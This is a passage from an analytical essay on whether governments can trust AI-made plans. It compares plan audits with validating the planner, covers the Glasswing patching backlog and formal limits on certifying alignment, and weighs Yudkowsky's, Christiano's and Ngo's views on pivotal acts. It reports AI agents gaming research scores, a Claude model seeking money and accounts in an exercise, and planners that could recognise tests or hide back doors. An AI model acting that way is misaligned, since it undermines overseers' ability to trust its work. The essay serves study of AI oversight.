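The actual time could be much shorter or longer than the average. There is a 58% chance that one of the first three plans passes, which takes at most 90 days, and an 18% chance that the first six all fail. In that case, the government has spent the full 180 days and has no plan, when it could have had a trusted adviser for this problem and later ones. If its lead is nine months and the roll-out takes three, it has also run out of time.

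Validation can also fail, and after 180 days the developer may have learnt only that it needs a different planner. A government with enough staff can pursue both routes at once and use whichever finishes first. If the planner turns out to be trustworthy, pursuing both takes 99 days on average and at most 180.

The comparison is fair only if both routes leave the government equally confident. Suppose validation would make the government 94% sure that a plan is sound. Of 100 audited plans, 25 pass, but five of those are flawed, so a pass makes the government only 80% sure. It therefore gives each plan that passes a second, independent audit, and 16 of the 20 sound plans and one of the five flawed ones pass again. That raises the government's confidence to 94%, but finding 17 acceptable plans now takes 125 audits. At 30 days per audit, each acceptable plan takes about 220 days, so validation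 is 40 days faster.

### Revisions and extra teams

The 120-day average also applies only if nobody changes the plan once it has passed. Suppose some pumps at the pilot sites restart more slowly than expected, and the schedule has to change. If the new schedule needs the same check as the original, it adds another 120 days on average, for a total of 240, compared with 180 for validation. If auditors can check the change on its own in 10 days, and half of all changes pass, each revision adds an average of 20 days. Three revisions would then bring the total to 180 days, and checking plans would no longer be faster than validation.

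A validated planner could revise the schedule at once. That matters most midway through a roll-out, when attackers can study the published patches and half the sites still lack them. The government can avoid some of these delays by asking for a conditional plan that allows for slow pumps, but the first audit will then take longer.

Extra teams speed up plan checking a great deal. If four teams each audit a different plan, there is a 68% chance that at least one plan passes in the first 30 days, and the average wait falls from 120 days to 44. This requires four teams of engineers who understand pump controllers, and about six audits on average instead of four. The calculation assumes that plans fail for unrelated reasons, but if the planner gets the standby pump wrong in all four, they will all fail.

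Validation is harder to speed up in this way because some of the evidence takes time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory test period before developers use a new model internally. The post points out that a short test is less likely to expose problems involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents.

### Where the repairs got stuck

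Real audits can easily take longer than 30 days. Five experts spent a month auditing OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof even though a computer had already checked its steps. The best public record for work like the patching plan comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months after the Glasswing project began, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to software maintainers. The count comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. Between early September and early November, the number marked fixed rose by only 15, while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

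KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger undercounts repairs. Anthropic also counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain VulnCheck's harsh tone. By either count, maintainers had still fixed only a small fraction of the flaws.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals for each stage on a dashboard:

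| Stage | Flaws by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found by AI, unconfirmed | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The first bottleneck was review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, confirming the flaws behind a plan with 6,000 patches would take the whole 180 days, and this is the easiest part of the check. To finish in 30 days, a government would need about six times as many reviewers.

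Faster review alone wouldn't have fixed many more flaws, because reports were arriving much faster than repairs. Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security, quoted the dashboard's figures for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. By November 2, Anthropic had reported another 3,491 and maintainers had patched another 532, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. At that rate of patching, clearing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take about four years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since more than half of the ledger's entries appeared after September 8 and many maintainers were still within the customary 90 days.

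Organisations that repair their own software can be far quicker. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used its model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. It attributed the difference largely to these firms fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, helped by staff it had moved to security work after delaying its next model. Many of those issues may have been much smaller than the flaws in the ledger.

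Some of the delay in repairs was time spent on further review. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. VulnCheck says that of 34 reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the project rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% confirmed flaws covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. KIberblick runs its own small search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports, which suggests that checking reports first can save time later, though a project of that size may have chosen easier cases.

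AI can also write patches, but people then have to check those too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models repair six complex flaws in real software. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. Better models now exist, and the researchers chose hard cases, so the results are weak evidence about routine repairs.

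The ledger counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, even if no waterworks has installed it, so it doesn't show whether installation was also slow. It does show a shortage of people who know the code well enough to review reports and repair the flaws. A government that hired them for its audits would take them away from the repairs.

### How long people spend checking an AI

Many of the available figures for checking the AI itself are waiting periods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law for the most advanced AI that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would limit how quickly AI can improve itself. One way to set that limit is to make developers wait before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times reports that Anthropic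 will wait only 14 days for now.

Other proposals cover a similar range. annawang would have developers use a model only for safety testing for at least 10 days, and might later raise that minimum to 90. annawang's post also mentions a much longer delay discussed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which would let only systems trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research.

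A fixed wait ends on its date whether or not the testers have learnt what they need to. Anthropic, by contrast, postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. But that delay is for improving safeguards in general, so it doesn't show how long it takes to validate a particular model.

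Evaluators who work inside a company can examine more than the finished model. Amodei wants them to have "employee-like access". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that researchers from METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Such access could help a government learn how a developer trained its planner and whether staff had seen it misbehave.

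METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Faster progress makes validation go out of date sooner. If a developer replaces its best model every four months and validation takes six, the newest validated planner will always be at least one generation behind. An older planner may still be good enough to find flaws in pump controllers, but by then rivals may be using stronger models to look for flaws to exploit.

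None of these waits or reviews establishes enough trust for a world-altering plan. Two weeks or three months of testing may well reveal that a model misbehaves, but finding no misbehaviour is weak evidence that the model is trustworthy if it can recognise the tests. The 180 days in the worked case are therefore a guess, and the true figure could be much higher.

Even 180 days may be too long. According to Amodei in ABC News, the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the government has time for three audits, which give a 58% chance that a plan passes, but no time to carry it out. In that case, neither route works unless the rivals slow down or agree to cooperate.

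A compulsory wait for every developer would add only limited time for checking. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are limited because developers would continue their research with their current best model, which would be only slightly weaker. Four months is enough for four 30-day audits, but not for 180 days of validation.

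### Can anyone certify an AI?

A formal proof that the planner is aligned would avoid the problem of clean test results that mean little. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of these properties:

- *Soundness* means that it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Generality* means that it certifies every aligned system, and that its certificates cover every possible input.
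- *Tractability* means that it finishes in polynomial time.

Any two of them are possible together. The result holds even with an exact mathematical definition of alignment, which nobody has yet produced.

The first of Agarwal's three arguments is the strongest. A procedure that is both sound and general has to be right about every system on every input. Even for simple neural networks and simple rules, a fast procedure of this kind could exist only if P equals NP. For models that can reason for an unlimited number of steps, no such procedure can exist, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem.

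The second argument is that two systems can give the same output for every input and still differ in alignment, because they work differently inside. A sound procedure would have to treat them alike, so it would be wrong about one. But the evidence offered for this mostly concerns systems that behaved alike in training and differently afterwards. Two planners that would write the same plan in every possible situation are equally safe to consult.

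The third argument is that a fast procedure can test only a finite number of inputs, and a misaligned system could misbehave on all the others. This is true of testing, but someone who reads a program can sometimes prove what it will do for every input, as with a program that sorts lists. The theorem holds despite these doubts, because the first argument alone rules out having all three properties.

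*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a related limit. No system that is both accurate and trusted can solve every problem that people can provably solve. Accurate means that the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted means that people assume it is accurate. In the simplest example, a program queries the system about whether the program itself will halt. If the answer is yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate system therefore can't answer yes, so the program stops. People who trust the system can work this out, but the system can't give that answer. The same limit applies to planning, but it should matter little for the patching plan, which doesn't depend on puzzles about the planner itself.

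Certification becomes possible if the developer gives up one of Agarwal's three properties. If it gives up tractability, it can use existing tools to check moderately large networks against simple rules. In the worst case, though, the time these tools need grows exponentially with network size, so they don't help a developer with a very large planner and a nine-month lead.

Without soundness, developers can rely on statistics, as with the pilot sites. A long run of successes is evidence that a planner rarely fails at similar tasks, but a nationwide roll-out would be a new kind of task. Agarwal suggests combining statistical tests with limited proofs and studies of a model's internal workings, which makes undetected misalignment less likely but still possible.

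A certificate can be limited to a certain range of inputs, such as requests to add length checks to pump controllers. Agarwal warns that this range has to match how people will use the system. The procedure can also reject any system it can't certify, just as a plan check can reject any plan people can't confirm. But a planner can quickly rewrite a rejected plan more simply, whereas nobody knows how to retrain a capable planner so that a fast procedure could certify it.

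## Can a plan be both checkable and strong enough to matter?

A government with a short lead can shorten the audit by asking the AI for a less ambitious plan, but the argument for checking plans works only if some plan can pass the audit and still be strong enough to matter. Yudkowsky thinks no such plan exists.

### Yudkowsky's argument

His list for MIRI gives the argument in a few compressed paragraphs. Written out, it has four premises:

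1. People can't already carry out a pivotal act by themselves, or they wouldn't be waiting for AI.
2. A plan for one must therefore rest on something that the planner knows and people don't. At the very least, the planner knows that this series of actions leads to the result people want.
3. People who lack that knowledge can't work out everything the plan will do.
4. A check makes a plan safe to use only if people can work out everything it will do.

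If all four hold, nobody can safely use a plan for a pivotal act on the strength of a human check.

People may be unable to do something for reasons other than ignorance. Any competent engineer knows how to add a length check, and the Glasswing backlog exists because there are too few engineers. Politics can also stop them. Yudkowsky writes that every known pivotal act is currently politically unacceptable. He answers that rivals of roughly equal ability will resist, so people need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves. That is plausible for burning all GPUs, but less so for an agreement that the rivals might want.

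The planner's extra knowledge may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe can't open it, but they can try the number once they're told it. The argument holds only if people still can't judge the plan after the planner has told them what it knows.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples suggests that a fact can be hard to discover but easy to confirm. For decades, most neural networks used an S-shaped function called a sigmoid, which passes on the training signal badly. A much better choice, the ReLU, returns its input or zero, whichever is larger. Researchers took decades to discover, validate and popularise it, but anyone who hears of it can train two small networks, one with each function, and compare them. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work. He thinks people could probably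 use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

He assumes the textbook is honest. If a scheming planner wrote it, readers would have to test every chapter, and some chapters might describe methods that fail only when used on a superintelligence. The ReLU is easy to confirm because its benefit appears at once and a failed test harms nobody.

Simple, testable facts can also have large effects outside computing. A drink of water, sugar and salt in the right proportions keeps most cholera patients alive, but doctors didn't establish this until the 1960s. In a refugee camp in 1971, the treatment cut deaths among patients from about 30% to under 4%. Any clinic could have checked the recipe by trying it, no matter who suggested it.

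Doctors who saw their patients recover still hadn't worked out everything the treatment would do. But nobody can do that for any plan, including a person's, so the last premise sets too high a standard. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could give such a guarantee even about an equally clever human who was trying to fool them. Banks and tax offices deal with such people every day by limiting how much damage an undetected trick can cause. A government does the same when it starts with a few pilot sites and keeps the old software ready.

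However, a pivotal act leaves little room for such limits. Yudkowsky notes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. An act that stops every rival also has to be hard for them to undo, which makes it hard to undo if it goes wrong. His argument is therefore strong against plans that work only at full scale and can't be reversed, but it doesn't show that every plan with a large effect is uncheckable.

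### An oracle that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky's unfinished dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* approaches the conflict from the other side, by making an AI safer until nothing useful is left. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and a critic finds a flaw in each version she suggests. She proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon, hiding its hardware from it and limiting its answers to a few bits. The critic objects that even a few bits are dangerous, because if people ask which of two policies is better, the AI can name the one that helps a hostile AI later, and nobody can tell.

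Finally, Alice lets the AI output only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, using the standard axioms of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof, reports a 0 or a 1, and is then destroyed with thermite. The critic agrees that this might work but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with implications for how the prime numbers are distributed. The critic asks how that would save the world. He says MIRI's researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they need, since most of their work is thinking up the theorems, and that the box would have advanced their field by perhaps a month. If the AI also suggested theorems, it could use them to introduce a harmful idea about how to design an AI.

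Alice's example has since come true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. People had already written the formal statement for Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it, so the AI had no influence over what it was proving.

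Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors on the day of the release. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. An old version of nanoda had accepted the fake Collatz disproof in July, but this time the community also had con-leche, a formally verified proof checker. Breitner (2026), who wrote con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

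People could accept the proof without understanding it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The result is an unusually clear example of a fact that was hard to discover but easy to confirm. It differs from Alice's oracle in that Alpöge published the whole proof, while her verifier would have revealed only a single bit.

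The proof supports the critic's concession that such a system might work. It also supports part of his complaint, since knowing the hypothesis is true hasn't made anybody safer from AI. The other famous AI results of 2026 mostly settled questions people had already asked, which fits his remark that thinking up the theorems is the harder part.

But engineers often do know which theorem they want to prove, such as "This controller never writes outside its 64 bytes." There would be many thousands like it for a country's infrastructure. A box that only proves theorems would be valuable for this kind of work. The critic would presumably still call it useless, by which he means useless for a pivotal act.

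The proof alarmed Yudkowsky. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes him as calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams adds that this could be wrong if the ability needed for such a proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

### Most plans that work gather power

Wentworth gives another reason to doubt that strong plans can be safe, one that doesn't depend on the planner's goals. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, retells it in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation between them. The argument starts with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so most of the plans near the top involve acquiring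 them. Most ways of acquiring power harm people, because a plan has to meet many complicated conditions to respect everything people care about. An honest oracle that picked a plan from the top of the list would therefore probably pick a harmful one.

Raemon and Wentworth argue that reading the plans and rejecting the bad ones may fail, because people may not be able to tell which plans are harmful and may have to read a huge number before they find a good one. If only one working plan in 1,000 is harmless, a team that takes two working days to check each plan would need about eight years, on average, to find a harmless one. Training the oracle to produce reasonable-looking plans could make matters worse by selecting for harmful plans that look reasonable.

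The count assumes that the oracle picks from the list more or less at random. Human researchers choose from the same list, and their plans for finding cancer drugs don't usually involve seizing power. A government can also make the list much shorter by restricting the form of the plan. If the planner may only propose changes to existing code, it can't propose most ways of acquiring money or influence, although it could still hide a back door in the code.

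Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals. He wrote that the argument clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, and guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis. He conceded, for the sake of argument, that it works for taking over the galaxy. Founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and solving the alignment problem lie somewhere in between. The argument is worded the same way for every goal, so it can't be used to tell where the danger starts.

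One commenter suggested that tasks are safer when they are easier and more isolated from the real world. Ngo accepted this but asked why the line should fall at that difficulty rather than at half or ten times that difficulty. Another commenter proposed a company that has to beat established competitors with a real product, because outwitting competitors is close to outwitting people in general.

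Even in chess, a planner that looks for the plan most likely to succeed can cause trouble. One commenter imagined an oracle that tells a player to ask their grandmaster opponent about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about an affair and loses on purpose. Ngo replied that a system doesn't need this kind of scheme to play chess extremely well, so training for good chess needn't produce one.

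Ngo also distinguishes an arbitrarily powerful AI, which everyone in the discussion considered dangerous, from the first AI that can do a given job. Humans took over the world without proving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution had made them better at building civilisations than at mathematics. An AI might have the opposite strengths and be able to do groundbreaking science while still being bad at taking over the world.

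The events of 2026 fit Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis, since the proof arrived without a catastrophe. They are less informative about his hope for an AI that is good at science and poor at pursuing goals in the world. Claude is a general-purpose model that also works as an agent. In one cybersecurity exercise, a Claude model tried to obtain money and accounts for its next step, a small example of the kind of plan Wentworth describes. The patching plan is less isolated than a theorem, because the planner has to think like an attacker to find the flaws.

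In an earlier debate with Yudkowsky, summarised on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Ngo proposed a planner that writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be noticeably less dangerous, but still dangerous. People could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical, and a plan that would kill the operators in that hypothetical might then kill the real ones. He thinks the danger comes from the structure of planning and remains even when the planner has no goal of acting. This is a reason to judge each plan on its contents, but the blog suggests that its readers may not be able to understand a plan that contains schematics for nanomachines.

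### Adding up smaller contributions

Christiano drops the requirement that any single plan be decisive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his list of useful contributions includes consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI could use to grow explosively. One example is badly protected computers, which an AI could take over to run more copies of itself. He expects early AI systems to carry out impressive projects by learning small tasks with quick feedback, which people then combine in large collaborations. Small tasks like these are much easier to check than a finished design for nanomachines.

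Small contributions can add up to a large reduction in risk if each one affects every source of it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and each of ten contributions removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Together they reduce the chance to about 3.5%. But if most of the danger comes from one careless developer who ignores all ten, the chance hardly falls. Yudkowsky expects the second case. He writes that an AI that is safe because it is weak doesn't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. The critic in his dialogue similarly dismisses the advance of mathematics as one more contribution to a big pool.

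Dividing the work also makes a missed flaw more likely but limits the damage it can do. If each of ten contributions has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the check missed, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does. A single decisive plan with the same check has only a 2% chance, but its flaw could be fatal everywhere at once. Ten limited flaws are usually better than one unlimited flaw, as long as people can find and repair them and a scheming planner hasn't designed them to work together.

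Christiano also disputes the assumption that an AI able to do decisive work could manipulate its checkers at will. He thinks AI systems could become superhuman at research before they become superhuman at persuasion, especially if developers train them mainly for research. There would then be a period when the planner's work was already very useful and its checkers could still judge it. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or how to tell whether a particular planner was still in it.

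### Infrastructure patches

Of the outputs considered here, patches for power grids and waterworks have the most developed checks, but how fast to roll them out nationally is still a matter of judgement.

Patches would help against only some of the disasters Yudkowsky describes. In one, an AI gets onto the internet and builds something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. Fewer hackable machines would make that harder. But in his usual example of a takeover, the AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and no patch to a pump controller would prevent this. By Christiano's standard the patching plan is strong enough to matter, though it falls short of a pivotal act.

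### Alignment research with a score

Alignment research could matter more, because a good method might make the next planner trustworthy. It is also harder to check, except where researchers can measure success with a number. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose such a problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). They wanted to train a strong model on answers from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are.

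The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap between the two models that training recovered. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on perfect answers, a strong model that reaches 75% after learning from the weak teacher scores 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different starting direction and a forum for sharing results, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

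The researchers understood and verified these methods in far less time than it would have taken to think of them, which supports Christiano's argument. But the score was easy to game. One agent changed its answer to a single test question, checked whether the score rose, and so learnt the right answer. Others noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they blocked the old ones.

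Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 when applied to mathematics but only 0.47 on code. The second-best method made results on code worse. Anthropic also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no significant improvement. A high test score was therefore only limited evidence that a method would work where it was needed.

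In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used stricter checks in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They studied ten failures, including flattery, deception and made-up facts. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model and tried to raise its scores on several benchmarks at once. The overall score was zero if any of these scores failed to improve. The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its result, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

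The top-scoring method for each failure also outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

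Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but this safeguard was weaker than it sounds. The best methods made the model worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed because a test with 200 prompts can't reliably distinguish a drop of that size from chance. A scheming planner could do a lot of damage through changes too small for such a test to detect reliably.

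In a trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and brought it to 65% on an alignment audit in about 60 hours. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper with a more cautious title, warns that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

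That warning limits how strong this output can be. Nobody has a benchmark for whether a superhuman planner is secretly disloyal, and a planner that recognised such a benchmark could pass it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues now see designing good evaluations as the main bottleneck, much as the critic in Yudkowsky's dialogue thought the hard part was choosing the theorems. The researchers hope a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let people extend automated research to problems without a clear score. The poor transfer to code and to Claude Sonnet 4 suggests they don't have a general solution yet.

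### Tools for verifying an agreement

A planner could also help states stop one another from building dangerous AI. Problems with verification have limited arms control agreements before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, largely because they couldn't agree on how to detect violations there.

Suppose two states want to cap the size of AI training runs without showing each other their models. A planner might design a device that keeps a sealed record of what each chip in a data centre computes, so that inspectors can rerun randomly chosen pieces inside a secure room. If forbidden training makes up 1% of the recorded work, inspectors who rerun 300 pieces have a 95% chance of catching at least one forbidden piece.

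Such a device is fairly easy to check. It has one narrow job, engineers can write a specification for much of it, and they can test it by trying to cheat it. Both states also have a strong reason to look for flaws, since each fears that the other will exploit them. They could still both miss a back door that only the planner knows about, so each should build its own devices from a design simple enough for its engineers to follow. The sampling doesn't cover hidden data centres. Finding those would take satellite images and records of electricity use and chip sales, which people can interpret without the planner.

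The device stops nobody unless governments sign and enforce an agreement. Yudkowsky argues in his list for MIRI that restraint by all the powerful actors would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. Software progress is harder to police because researchers can test many improvements on a modest number of machines. Christiano agrees that such a policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better chances than Yudkowsky gives humanity.

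If states did adopt it, this tool could come closer to achieving the purpose of a pivotal act than patches or benchmark scores, and it wouldn't require any discovery that people can't understand. A postponement would also be useful, because one year without larger training runs would leave time for the 180 days of validation that a government with a three-month lead doesn't have time for.
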